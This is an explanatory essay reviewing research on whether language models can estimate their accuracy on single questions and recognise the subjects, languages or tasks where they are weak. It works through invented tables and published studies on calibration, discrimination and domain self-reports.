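# Can language models know where the edges of their own competence lie?

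## How does doubting one answer differ from knowing a weak area?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and train it on an enormous collection of documents. They adjust the parameters a little at a time so that the words that actually came next receive higher probabilities. Further training turns the result into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. The model picks up facts from the documents rather than having them entered by hand. For example, it might be able to recall a rule of Danish tenancy law because some documents discussed the rule and storing it made their wording easier to predict.

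Researchers have spent years studying whether a language model can sensibly estimate the chance that its own answer is right. They have done far less work on whether a model can recognise that a whole subject, language or period is a weak area for it. A model can have either ability without the other, though people easily confuse the two.

### How knowledge gets in, and why so unevenly

How well a model learns a fact depends in large part on how often its training text repeats it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts about nonexistent things, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They added documents restating these facts to the training text at controlled rates, then tested the trained models with multiple-choice questions. Models that had not seen the facts scored at chance. Accuracy rose roughly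 logarithmically with the number of exposures, so each further mention helped less than the one before. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that removed documents instead. Researchers trained a model, deleted the documents relevant to certain trivia questions, and trained it again. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions that had had few, because the model had already done badly on those.

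*LMEnt* (2025) describes models whose training text researchers can search. How often a fact appeared in that text did not by itself determine when a model learned or forgot it. Further training does not easily fill gaps in knowledge, either. In the experiments of *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models trained on new documents barely learned facts about rarely mentioned entities, and never learned some of those facts at all.

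People write much more about some things than others, so models have more to learn from in some domains than in others. A domain here is any kind of question or task, grouped by subject, language, time period or skill, and a model's *coverage* of a domain is the amount of usable material it absorbed about it. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million indexed works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Ten real references are also harder to produce when so few works exist, so memory doesn't explain the whole gap. Across 16 models of known size, the score followed an S-shaped curve in 1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S*,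 where *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of works on the topic. According to this fit, a model must be about twice as large to reach the same score on a topic with a tenth of the literature. However, the fit is only a correlation, and it leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained.

In the bilingual models that Gaber and colleagues trained, learning a fact in one language hardly helped the model answer questions about it in the other. For English and Arabic, reading an invented fact once in the other language had 0.9% of the effect of reading it once in the language of the question in a model with 360 million parameters, and 5.9% in one with 7 billion. There was no measurable transfer even between two copies of English that differed only in the symbols used to represent them to the model. Commercial models are much larger and may transfer more between languages, but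 that transfer clearly can't be relied on to make up for a language having little text of its own.

Training data is also uneven over time, with relatively little about the last few months before its cutoff date, because people had not yet written much about those events.

### One answer, or a whole domain

*Per-question confidence* is a model's estimate of the chance that it answers one question correctly. The model may state this estimate ("I'm 70% sure"), or researchers may get it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. A *domain self-report* is what a model says about its own accuracy or coverage across a domain, for example that it would get about 40% of questions on Danish law right.

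Per-question confidence can be good in two separate ways, which Steyvers and Peters (2025) explain for both people and machines in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. For example, 75% of the answers a model gives at 75% confidence should be right. *Discrimination*, which psychologists call sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. It is commonly measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a model can do well on either while doing badly on the other. Users will misread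 a badly calibrated score, but a score with no discrimination gives them no information about which answers to trust.

Neither property amounts to knowing a weak area, as an invented example shows. Two models answer the same ten questions, five in arithmetic and five in Danish law, and get the same ones right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Arithmetic | Danish law | All ten |
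|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Model A's confidence in each answer | 70% | 70% | 70% on average |
| Model B's confidence in each answer | 100% | 40% | 70% on average |

Model A is perfectly calibrated overall. It gave ten answers with 70% confidence each, and seven were right. But its confidence was 30 percentage points too low on arithmetic and 30 points too high on law, and the two errors cancel. Its output gives users no reason to check the legal answers before the arithmetic.

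This kind of cancelling is common in real models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, tested twelve models on four sets of questions and searched for groups of similar questions on which confidence ran consistently too high or too low. In 18 of the 48 model and question-set combinations, the worse of these groups had a calibration error at least 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) above the overall figure, and it contained an average of 41% of the test questions. The groups need not match school subjects, so a developer who checks calibration subject by subject can still miss them.

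Unlike Model A, Model B has confidence that matches its accuracy in arithmetic and in law taken separately, and its lower confidence in law identifies the weak area. But it gives 40% to all five legal answers, two correct and three wrong, so a lawyer reading them learns to distrust all five without learning which two to keep. Model B's discrimination score over all ten questions is 0.86, which looks respectable but comes entirely from telling arithmetic apart from law, because the model cannot rank its answers within either subject. A high discrimination score on a mixed test may therefore reflect only an ability to tell which subjects are hard.

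*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a problem similar to Model B's. It examines one model's answers on computer security that had received confidence scores between 70% and 80%. The average score was 76% and 75% of the answers were right, so the scores were sound for the subject as a whole. But when the model's written reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50% of its final answers were right, compared with 91% of the rest, at nearly the same confidence. The scores came from a separate predictor that the researchers had fitted to the model's answers, so the case shows that the pattern can arise, but not what confidence the model itself would have stated.

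An average can also hide errors in a model's predictions about its accuracy in different domains. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models that handle images and text to predict their accuracy on eleven kinds of visual task. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and scored 87%. It predicted its lowest accuracy for finding details in high-resolution images, but scored 94% on that task, one of its best results.

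### An older distinction from psychology

In 1979 the developmental psychologist John Flavell drew a similar distinction within *metacognition*, or thinking about one's own thinking. Metacognitive experiences arise during a task, like a sinking feeling over one question in a physics exam. Metacognitive knowledge consists of lasting beliefs about oneself and others as thinkers. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, give the example of someone who believes they are better at tennis than at golf. They call metacognitive experiences "local" and metacognitive knowledge "global". They criticize research on people for focusing mostly on the local kind, for which good measures exist, and research on language models has also leaned toward it.

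People judge their overall performance partly from their confidence in individual decisions. In *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, participants completed short blocks of a visual task and then judged how well they had done. Their judgements followed changes in their accuracy and confidence within the block, even though the difficulty stayed constant. The two kinds of confidence can still differ. Katyal and Fleming cite work in which people with stronger compulsive symptoms were more confident than others in single decisions but less confident in their overall ability.

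A language model does not automatically learn its weak areas from repeated doubts, as a person can. Its parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so giving ten thousand low-confidence answers on Danish law does not change it, and it has no access to those answers unless someone supplies a record of them. Anything it can say about its weak areas has to come from training or from what it can compute when asked.

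### Weak performance is not the same as thin training data

A model may have low accuracy on a subject, have seen little of it in training, or be aware of either fact. These are three different claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. For example, if a model keeps failing questions on Danish law, that is weak evidence that it read little Danish law in training. If it also says it is unsure about the subject, that is weak evidence that it knows it read little.

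A model can have low accuracy on facts it has stored, because it may fail to retrieve them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing piece. To test retrieval, they asked questions without that context, in different wordings and in both directions, such as "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet they could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. The recall test was stricter, since a model had to answer all four questions about a fact correctly, whereas success on either of two tasks counted as storage. Even so, much of the difficulty with obscure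 facts seems to lie in retrieval. For the leading models, storage was a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, while recall was often more than 25 points lower.

Wikipedia is probably among the sources that models' training text covers best, so these figures do not apply to Danish statutes, which a model may well never have seen. An observer cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model has seen a subject in training, because a model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text and can fail at research mathematics after reading a great deal of it.

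Most studies can check only the claim about accuracy, because that needs only questions with known answers. Checking the claim about coverage requires the training documents, which developers rarely publish. Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text of any model they tested, so they used the number of indexed scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in. Gaber and colleagues could control coverage because they trained their own models, which were far smaller than today's commercial ones.

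A model's account of itself supports only limited conclusions, because outsiders can't always check it. A test can confirm or refute a model's prediction that it would get 40% of a set of questions right. But if a model says it saw little Danish law in training, only the developer could check that for most commercial models. The statement may be true even if the model does well on Danish law.

### Deciding before there is an answer

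Knowing a model's weak areas is useful because it can guide decisions before the model answers anything. Someone about to give a model two hundred Danish contracts has to decide beforehand whether to use it and how much human checking to pay for. A similar choice arises whenever a model can either search for sources or answer from memory. Kim and Moon give the example of a model that reads small text badly and could pass on document-reading work before trying a single question. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *LADDER* that an accurate profile of a model's strengths by domain would help in deciding when its work needs extra verification. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe a medical system that answers "I don't know" when a question falls outside its scope and sends the case to a clinician.

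Even coarse knowledge helps a lot with decisions like these. If a lawyer reviews any answer from the two invented models with confidence below 60%, none of Model A's answers are reviewed, and its three wrong legal answers go out. All five of Model B's legal answers go to the lawyer, who reviews two correct ones needlessly but can catch every mistake.

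## How well do models judge single questions, and why does that not settle the matter?

Much of the research on per-question confidence goes back to work at Anthropic. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and measured two probabilities.

They called the first one P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is right. For example, a model is asked who the third US president was and answers "James Monroe". The researchers show it the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "true". Without solved examples to imitate, the models mostly gave values near 50%, which were poorly calibrated. Twenty solved examples made P(True) much better calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts side by side also helped on short-answer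 tasks. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were then far more likely to be correct than its answers in general.

The second probability is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It is the model's estimate, before it answers, that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had to train a model to produce this estimate. They had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, then added a small extra output and trained it to predict the share of correct answers from the question. They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gain. P(IK) therefore measures what a model can learn to predict about itself, which may be more than a model without this training can report when asked.

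### A predictor that had seen only trivia

P(IK) was very well calibrated on new trivia questions. The researchers also tested the same predictor on arithmetic, programming and other tasks it had not trained on. They scored its discrimination by the *area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*, which most later studies also use. In an invented example of how this measure works, a model answers five law questions and five physics questions, with the same five confidence levels in each subject.

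| Confidence | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | 0.83 |
| Physics | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | 0.50 |

We draw the curve for law by trusting no answers at first, then lowering the bar one answer at a time from 90% to 50%. Each of the three right answers moves the curve up by a third when it clears the bar, and each of the two wrong ones moves it sideways by a half. The law curve goes up, up, sideways, up, sideways, and the area beneath it is 5/6. This equals the chance, described earlier, that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, which is true of five of the six possible pairs in law but only three of six in physics. The area for all ten answers together is 0.67, which does not show that confidence in physics is no better than chance at separating right answers from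 wrong ones.

Kadavath and colleagues found these areas for their largest model. Neither version of the predictor had been trained on the math word problems.

| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Math word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

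The predictor carried over only partly to new tasks, and the accuracy of its probabilities suffered more than its ranking of questions. On the last-word task, the trivia-trained version had some ability to rank the questions, but it gave almost every question a low probability and so badly underestimated how well the model did overall. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), was 0.43. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% would have scored 0.25. Arithmetic showed a milder form of the same problem. The ranking was excellent from the start, but the Brier score improved from 0.19 to 0.04 once the training included arithmetic.

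That was an early sign that a model can judge single questions well without judging whole domains well. The researchers also recognized that P(IK) might partly reflect how hard a question is for any model, and found that each model predicted its own knowledge only somewhat better than another model's.

### Predictions before the work, and choices instead of statements

More recent studies mostly ask ordinary models for their *stated confidence*, the confidence a model expresses in words or numbers. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt each task. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning because a model that can reason first could solve the task before estimating its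 chances.

Every model predicted that it would solve more tasks than it did. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were a partial exception. Their overconfidence fell steadily as their general capability rose, and they seemed to be getting better at distinguishing the tasks, though most were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models.

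The average of a model's 1,140 predictions is in effect a domain estimate for Python programming, and it was too high for every model. Barkan and colleagues also gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 longer software tasks, asking them to re-estimate their probability of success after each use of a tool. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Examples of their own past failures helped some models but not others. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which have since had several successors, so the amount of overconfidence may well have changed.

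Stated confidence in general may also be unreliable evidence, because a model has read many people saying how sure they are and may say "80%" only because people tend to say it in that context. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore looks at how models use their confidence, with a method adapted from experiments in which animals can opt out of a trial when they are unsure. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is the highest team score, so the model should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

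Ackerman compared these choices with the model's right and wrong answers to the same questions in an earlier test, after controlling statistically for the subject, the length of the question and other visible cues. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the highest value among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. For some models, Ackerman could also see the *answer probability*, the probability that the model's computation assigns to the answer it gives, and measure how widely probability was spread over the possible answers. This spread matched the choices better, reaching almost 0.5, so these models seem to have a usable internal signal that they use rather poorly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two players would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of science questions and 8.6 on one set of factual questions.

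Because Ackerman removed the effect of subject, the 0.3 leaves out the kind of knowledge that a domain self-report would need. The results on visible cues are more relevant to that knowledge. Together with a model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, these cues often predicted its choices at least as well as its own earlier results did. Nearly 30% of the cues that made a significant difference shifted the models' choices in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed more often on questions that asked for a number, as if they were weak at them, although they had done better than average on those questions.

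### Informative in one subject, useless in another

Real models show a contrast similar to the one between law and physics in the invented table. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) gave 33 models up to 1,500 questions each from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. He sorted the questions by subject into six groups of 250. Averaged over the models, the area under the curve was 0.75 for applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, around 0.70 for factual recall, social subjects and the humanities, and about 0.66 for natural science and formal reasoning. The only statistically solid result was the applied group's lead over every group except factual recall.

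Cacioli found no pattern of confidence being least informative where models know least. Of the six groups of questions, the applied ones had the lowest average accuracy, at 83%, and the humanities the highest, at 92%. A model's weak subjects are therefore not a reliable guide to where its confidence can be trusted.

A single model's area can vary far more between subjects than these averages do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had an area of 0.71 over all its questions, but 0.89 in applied subjects and 0.49 in natural science, which is no better than chance. Cacioli's error margins for the two subjects are far from overlapping. But this was the widest gap among 33 models, and the run covered only 981 questions, so I expect a repeat would show a smaller gap.

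Cacioli warns against reading much into the profile of any one model. When he split each model's questions into random halves, the pattern over the six groups in one half only weakly predicted the pattern in the other (the median correlation was 0.16). Good models make few mistakes, typically about 20 per group here, and the area depends heavily on those few. The results also depend on how the models are asked. Twenty of them had also taken a different test, in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer. How well those choices separated right answers from wrong ones did not predict at all how well the models' stated confidence did so.

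Even data processing can make a model look worse than it is. The first version of the atlas put the open model GPT-oss-120B close to chance, at 0.53. But 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence values were a default of 50, which Cacioli's software had filled in wherever it found no number. Without those values, the figure is 0.80.

A second study uses answer probability instead of stated confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran four small open models on 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of randomness, 224,000 trials in all. He measured how much the confidence tells an observer about whether an answer is right:

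information share = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

Here *H* is the observer's uncertainty about correctness before seeing the confidence, and *I* is the part of it that the confidence removes. The share ranges from 0, where the confidence removes none of the uncertainty, to 1, where it removes all of it. Among trivia topics, science and technology had the lowest share for all four models. With Google's Gemma 2, confidence removed about 28% of the uncertainty on pop culture questions and 8% on science and technology questions.

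Both studies, using different models and different kinds of confidence, point to science as a subject where confidence is a poor guide. This is suggestive, but the two sets of science questions have little in common and the four small models are far from today's best. Cacioli also had to withdraw a finding, reported in earlier versions of the paper, that more accurate models had less informative confidence. The automatic marking had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because it failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences, and the pattern disappeared after the correction.

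Per-question confidence is still useful in practice. The version of Llama 3 8B without assistant training answers 48% of trivia questions correctly. Among the half of its answers with the highest probability, 74% are correct.

### What the guessing rate counts

For current commercial models, the best-known figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests them independently. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the firm's test, which began with 6,000 difficult questions from six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, and the instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The "hallucination rate" is then

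incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, so it can be low even for a model that is usually wrong when it answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates in 2025, at 26%, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong. Artificial Analysis (2025) described the rate as how often a model guesses when it lacks the knowledge. This is slightly imprecise, because the rate also counts false things that a model has learned and confidently repeats.

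In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the rate at 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Because the questions changed, the OpenAI and Gemini figures are not directly comparable.

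These differences are very large, but they partly reflect how willing a model is to answer. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly doing better than such a model, because its rate and its net score of 54 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) together imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and declines or only partly answers the rest.

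The rate would be more useful for finding weak areas if it were reported separately for law, health and other domains. The benchmark's page breaks down only the net score by domain, and models with very different rates can have the same net score. A net score of 20 in law could come from a model that never admits ignorance and gets 60% of questions right and 40% wrong, or from one that gets 20% right and declines the other 80%. The page also scales the scores within each domain, from the worst model to the best. That helps a law firm choose between models, but it does not show whether a given model is weaker in law than in health.

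### From single questions to a whole domain

If a model's confidence in single questions were good enough, a domain estimate might seem to follow by simple arithmetic. Take *n* questions from the domain, get the model's confidence *c* in each, and average:

estimated accuracy = (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ) / *n*

If a model's confidence averages 60% across questions in Danish tenancy law, that implies it will get about 60% of them right. This estimate works for the whole domain only if the questions are representative of it and the model's average confidence is lower in domains where its accuracy is lower.

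A model's average confidence in a domain can match its accuracy even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, as with the invented Model B in both arithmetic and law. The arithmetic results of Kadavath and colleagues showed that separating them doesn't guarantee this match.

Overconfidence does less damage when it is the same in every domain. A model whose confidence is 20 points too high in each one will still rank them correctly. A model that is equally confident in everything, like the invented Model A, cannot tell which domain is its weakest. Barkan and colleagues tested only programming, so their results don't show which of these cases real models are closer to. Ackerman's models passed on the number questions they were good at, which is slight evidence of a worse case, where a model is less confident in the domains it is better at.

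In all these experiments the researchers supplied representative questions, so the need for them is easy to overlook. A user who asks "How good are you at Danish tenancy law?" names a subject but supplies no questions. The model would have to generate them itself, and would probably start with the rules covered most in its training data. Suppose there are 100 rules and the model can answer questions about 30 of them. It generates 20 questions, 15 of which concern those 30 rules, and correctly judges whether it could answer each one. It would estimate its accuracy at 75%, when the true figure is 30%.

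## How can knowledge of one's own weak areas be measured?

Researchers test a domain self-report by comparing a model's stated accuracy in each domain with its measured accuracy on questions from that domain. However, a report can come close to the results without containing anything specific to that model.

### Level, order and own pattern

A model's report of how well it does in each domain can be right about three things: its overall accuracy (*level*), which domains are harder for it than others (*order*), and where it is stronger or weaker than other models (*own pattern*). Order and own pattern are easy to confuse because much of a domain's difficulty is common to all models (*shared difficulty*). Every model does worse on obscure medieval charters than on capital cities, so a model can predict that gap in its own results without knowing anything about itself.

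In the invented example below, all figures are percentages, and Reports A, B and C are three self-reports the same model might give.

| | Geography | Biology | Law | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' average accuracy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| This model's accuracy | 80 | 84 | 66 | 50 |
| Report A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Report B | 85 | 75 | 65 | 55 |
| Report C | 75 | 90 | 70 | 45 |

Let *sᵢ* be the stated accuracy in domain *i*, *aᵢ* the actual accuracy, and *s̄* and *ā* their averages over all *n* domains. The most obvious measure is the average distance between the two lists. Yin and colleagues subtract it from 1 and call the result *Capability Boundary Fidelity* (CBF), so a perfect report scores 1:

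mean absolute error = (|*s*₁ − *a*₁| + … + |*sₙ* − *aₙ*|) / *n*

CBF = 1 − mean absolute error

Report A's estimates are off by 10, 14, 4 and 20 points, an average of 12, so its CBF is 0.88. That is a good score, even though the report gives the same estimate for geography and chess. A constant report scores well whenever the actual accuracies happen to be close to its value. This also happens with real data. Yin and colleagues estimated models' accuracy from simulated user feedback. For 14 of 18 models, using one overall average for every domain gave a higher CBF than four methods that estimated each domain separately.

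They therefore add a measure of level and a measure that ignores level:

signed bias = *s̄* − *ā*

centred shape error = average of |(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) − (*aᵢ* − *ā*)|

All three reports average 70%, which is the model's true average, so their signed bias is 0. The shape error is 0.12 for Report A and 0.05 for both B and C.

Kim and Moon score the order by taking domains two at a time:

share of pairs ordered correctly = pairs where the domain with lower *s* also has lower *a* / all pairs

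Report B gets five of the six pairs right, all except geography and biology. Kim and Moon also weight each pair by the gap in actual accuracy, since misordering two domains with nearly equal accuracy does little harm. With these weights, Report B scores 97%.

But Report B is the other models' average minus 5 points in every domain. A model could produce it from published test results without any information about its own strengths. Report B has the same CBF and shape error as Report C, so neither measure separates knowledge of this particular model from knowledge of which domains are hard for models in general.

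Kim and Moon separate the two with a *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the other models' average accuracy, *rᵢ*, already explains. They fit one straight line that predicts the model's actual accuracy from *rᵢ* and another that predicts its stated accuracy from *rᵢ*:

*aᵢ* = α + β*rᵢ* + *eᵢ*

*sᵢ* = α′ + β′*rᵢ* + *dᵢ*

partial correlation = correlation between the leftovers *dᵢ* and *eᵢ*

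In the example, the first line is *a* = 1.08*r* − 11, and the leftovers *e* are −6.2, +8.6, +1.4 and −3.8. The model is better at biology and worse at geography than other models' results would suggest. Report C's leftovers are −11.5, +14.5, +5.5 and −8.5, which exaggerate the same pattern. Reports A and B lie exactly on a line, so they have no leftovers and count as 0.

| | CBF | Signed bias | Shape error | Pairs right | Partial correlation |
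|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 | none (all tied) | 0 |
| Report B | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 of 6 | 0 |
| Report C | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 6 of 6 | 0.99 |

Only Report C shows self-knowledge, meaning knowledge of where this particular model is weak. If Report C were 30 points lower in every domain, its ranking of the domains and its partial correlation would stay the same, but its CBF would drop to 0.70, well below Report A's.

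Subtracting *rᵢ* from both lists before correlating them can create a correlation by itself, because both sets of differences then contain *rᵢ*. Kim and Moon calculated that a constant report would have scored +0.34 this way for one of their models.

### Noise, shared beliefs and how much there is to know

Four domains make a clear example, but they are too few for a good experiment. If a report's departures from the line were pure noise, its partial correlation would still exceed 0.7 a quarter of the time with four domains, compared with about 1% of the time with the eleven that Kim and Moon used.

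The actual accuracies are also only estimates. The standard error of an accuracy *a* measured on *m* questions is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*), which is about 9 points for 80% accuracy on 20 questions. The model in the example is 4 points better at biology than at geography, and a tester would need roughly 740 questions in each subject for that gap to be twice its standard error. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used just 20 questions for each subject of the exam collection MMLU. To allow for this, it estimated a *noise ceiling*, the correlation a perfect predictor would reach with measurements that noisy, and excluded cases where the ceiling was too low.

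A partial correlation can also be positive because models share beliefs about themselves. If all models rate reading text in images as easy, a model that happens to be unusually good at it will look self-aware. Kim and Moon check for this by swapping in the predictions that other models made about themselves. A model's own predictions must match its residuals better than the other models' predictions do. As another control, Blandfort and Pawar ask the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If those answers are just as accurate, the model has probably not drawn on anything specific to itself.

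A test can find self-knowledge only if models differ enough for there to be something to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the size of the own pattern as

own share = 1 − (*correlation with other models' average* / *noise ceiling*)²

Only about 4% of the reliable differences in a model's accuracy between MMLU subjects were its own pattern, meaning differences that other models' results didn't explain. Kim and Moon found a much larger share in visual tasks. They attributed 44% of the variation in accuracy to the difficulty of the task, 36% to the overall level of the model and 20% to the remainder, which is mostly own pattern. If level is left out, own pattern makes up almost a third of the variation. The two methods are not identical, but the gap is large enough to affect how results should be read. A model that shows no knowledge of its own pattern over MMLU subjects had very little to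 report, so the same failure on visual tasks is stronger evidence that a model doesn't know its weak areas.

### Twenty models and one sense of difficulty

Confidence that looks like a model's self-knowledge may be mostly shared with other models. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models from seven developers to predict, yes or no, whether they could answer questions from six collections covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then compared the predictions with how the models performed.

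Moran and Whiting's factor analysis assumes that each model has an internal estimate of each question's difficulty and answers yes when that estimate is below the model's threshold. Two teachers might similarly judge which of 100 questions a class can answer, with one saying yes to 80 and the other to 50. If they have the same sense of difficulty, the strict teacher's 50 are all among the lenient teacher's 80, so they disagree only on questions that the lenient teacher accepts. If they don't, each accepts some questions that the other rejects. Moran and Whiting used the pattern of disagreements to estimate how similar each pair of models would be without their different thresholds (the *tetrachoric correlation*). They then worked out how many separate scales of difficulty were needed to explain the correlations across all pairs.

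Moran and Whiting posed questions from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, without supplying the passages. On these questions, one scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in underlying confidence, far more than any other. A single scale was also the strongest on broader exam questions and legal questions, though less clearly. On mathematics and programming, the replies violated the method's assumptions, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

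The models' shared estimate of difficulty is not very accurate, either. On SQuAD, a question's place on the confidence scale correlated at 0.59 with its place on a similar scale of actual performance. Excluding the questions on which nearly all models agreed lowered the correlation to 0.23, so much of the match comes from questions that are very easy or very hard for nearly all models.

The pairwise test comes closer to capturing a model's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses. It measures whether a model that says it can answer a question does better on it than a model that says it cannot. Moran and Whiting summarised the results for every pair of models with Kendall's τ, a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means that differences in confidence are unrelated to differences in performance. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. On SQuAD the effect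 disappeared when they compared only models of similar overall accuracy. This control is needed because a weak model that always says no and always fails will look well calibrated next to a strong one, even though its confidence carries no information about individual questions.

One mathematics set was an exception. Its average was 0.072, and this did not shrink among equally accurate models. The effect came from pairs in which only one model had special training in reasoning. When the researchers asked the reasoning-trained model whether it could solve a problem, it often went ahead and solved it.

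Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as judging an ability without exercising it, so a model that tries sample questions before assessing itself does not qualify. The definition suits their question, but it is stricter than most users need. A lawyer who asks how well a model knows Danish law, for example, would have no reason to object if the model tested itself before answering.

The yes/no format is a more serious limit, as the researchers partly acknowledge. It hides the difference between being 55% and 95% sure, and they recorded only one reply per question. τ on single questions can also be small when a model has real knowledge of which subjects it is better at. Suppose model A gets 75% of law questions and 65% of physics questions right, and model B has the opposite strengths. Each says yes to everything in its better subject and no to everything in the other. Even with this perfect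 knowledge of their own patterns, τ would be only about 0.15 if each subject had equally many questions and mistakes were independent, because luck decides so many single questions. The measured averages are well below that. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, therefore probably had little knowledge of this kind, but a test on single questions could easily miss weak knowledge.

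Moran and Whiting also compared each model's confidence with the consensus of all the models. To predict whether GPT-4o would solve a mathematics problem, they asked it the yes/no question 20 times and used its share of yes replies. This gave an area under the curve of 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the share of all models that said yes. The consensus did better in six of seven such comparisons and nearly tied in the seventh. This does not prove that the single model had no information of its own, because averaging over many models also cancels out random errors.

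### Can a model know something about itself that others cannot?

The partial correlation shows whether a report contains the model's own pattern, but not where the information came from. Researchers use the term *privileged access* for information about a model that the model can use and an outsider cannot. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say that a model introspects only if its method is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. Reading one's own temperature off a thermometer does not qualify, since anyone else in the room could do it.

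*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for privileged access. The researchers trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers, such as the second letter of the word they would use to continue a sentence. They also trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Extra examples did not close the gap. If the examples were the only source of information, both models should have predicted the first model's behaviour about equally well.

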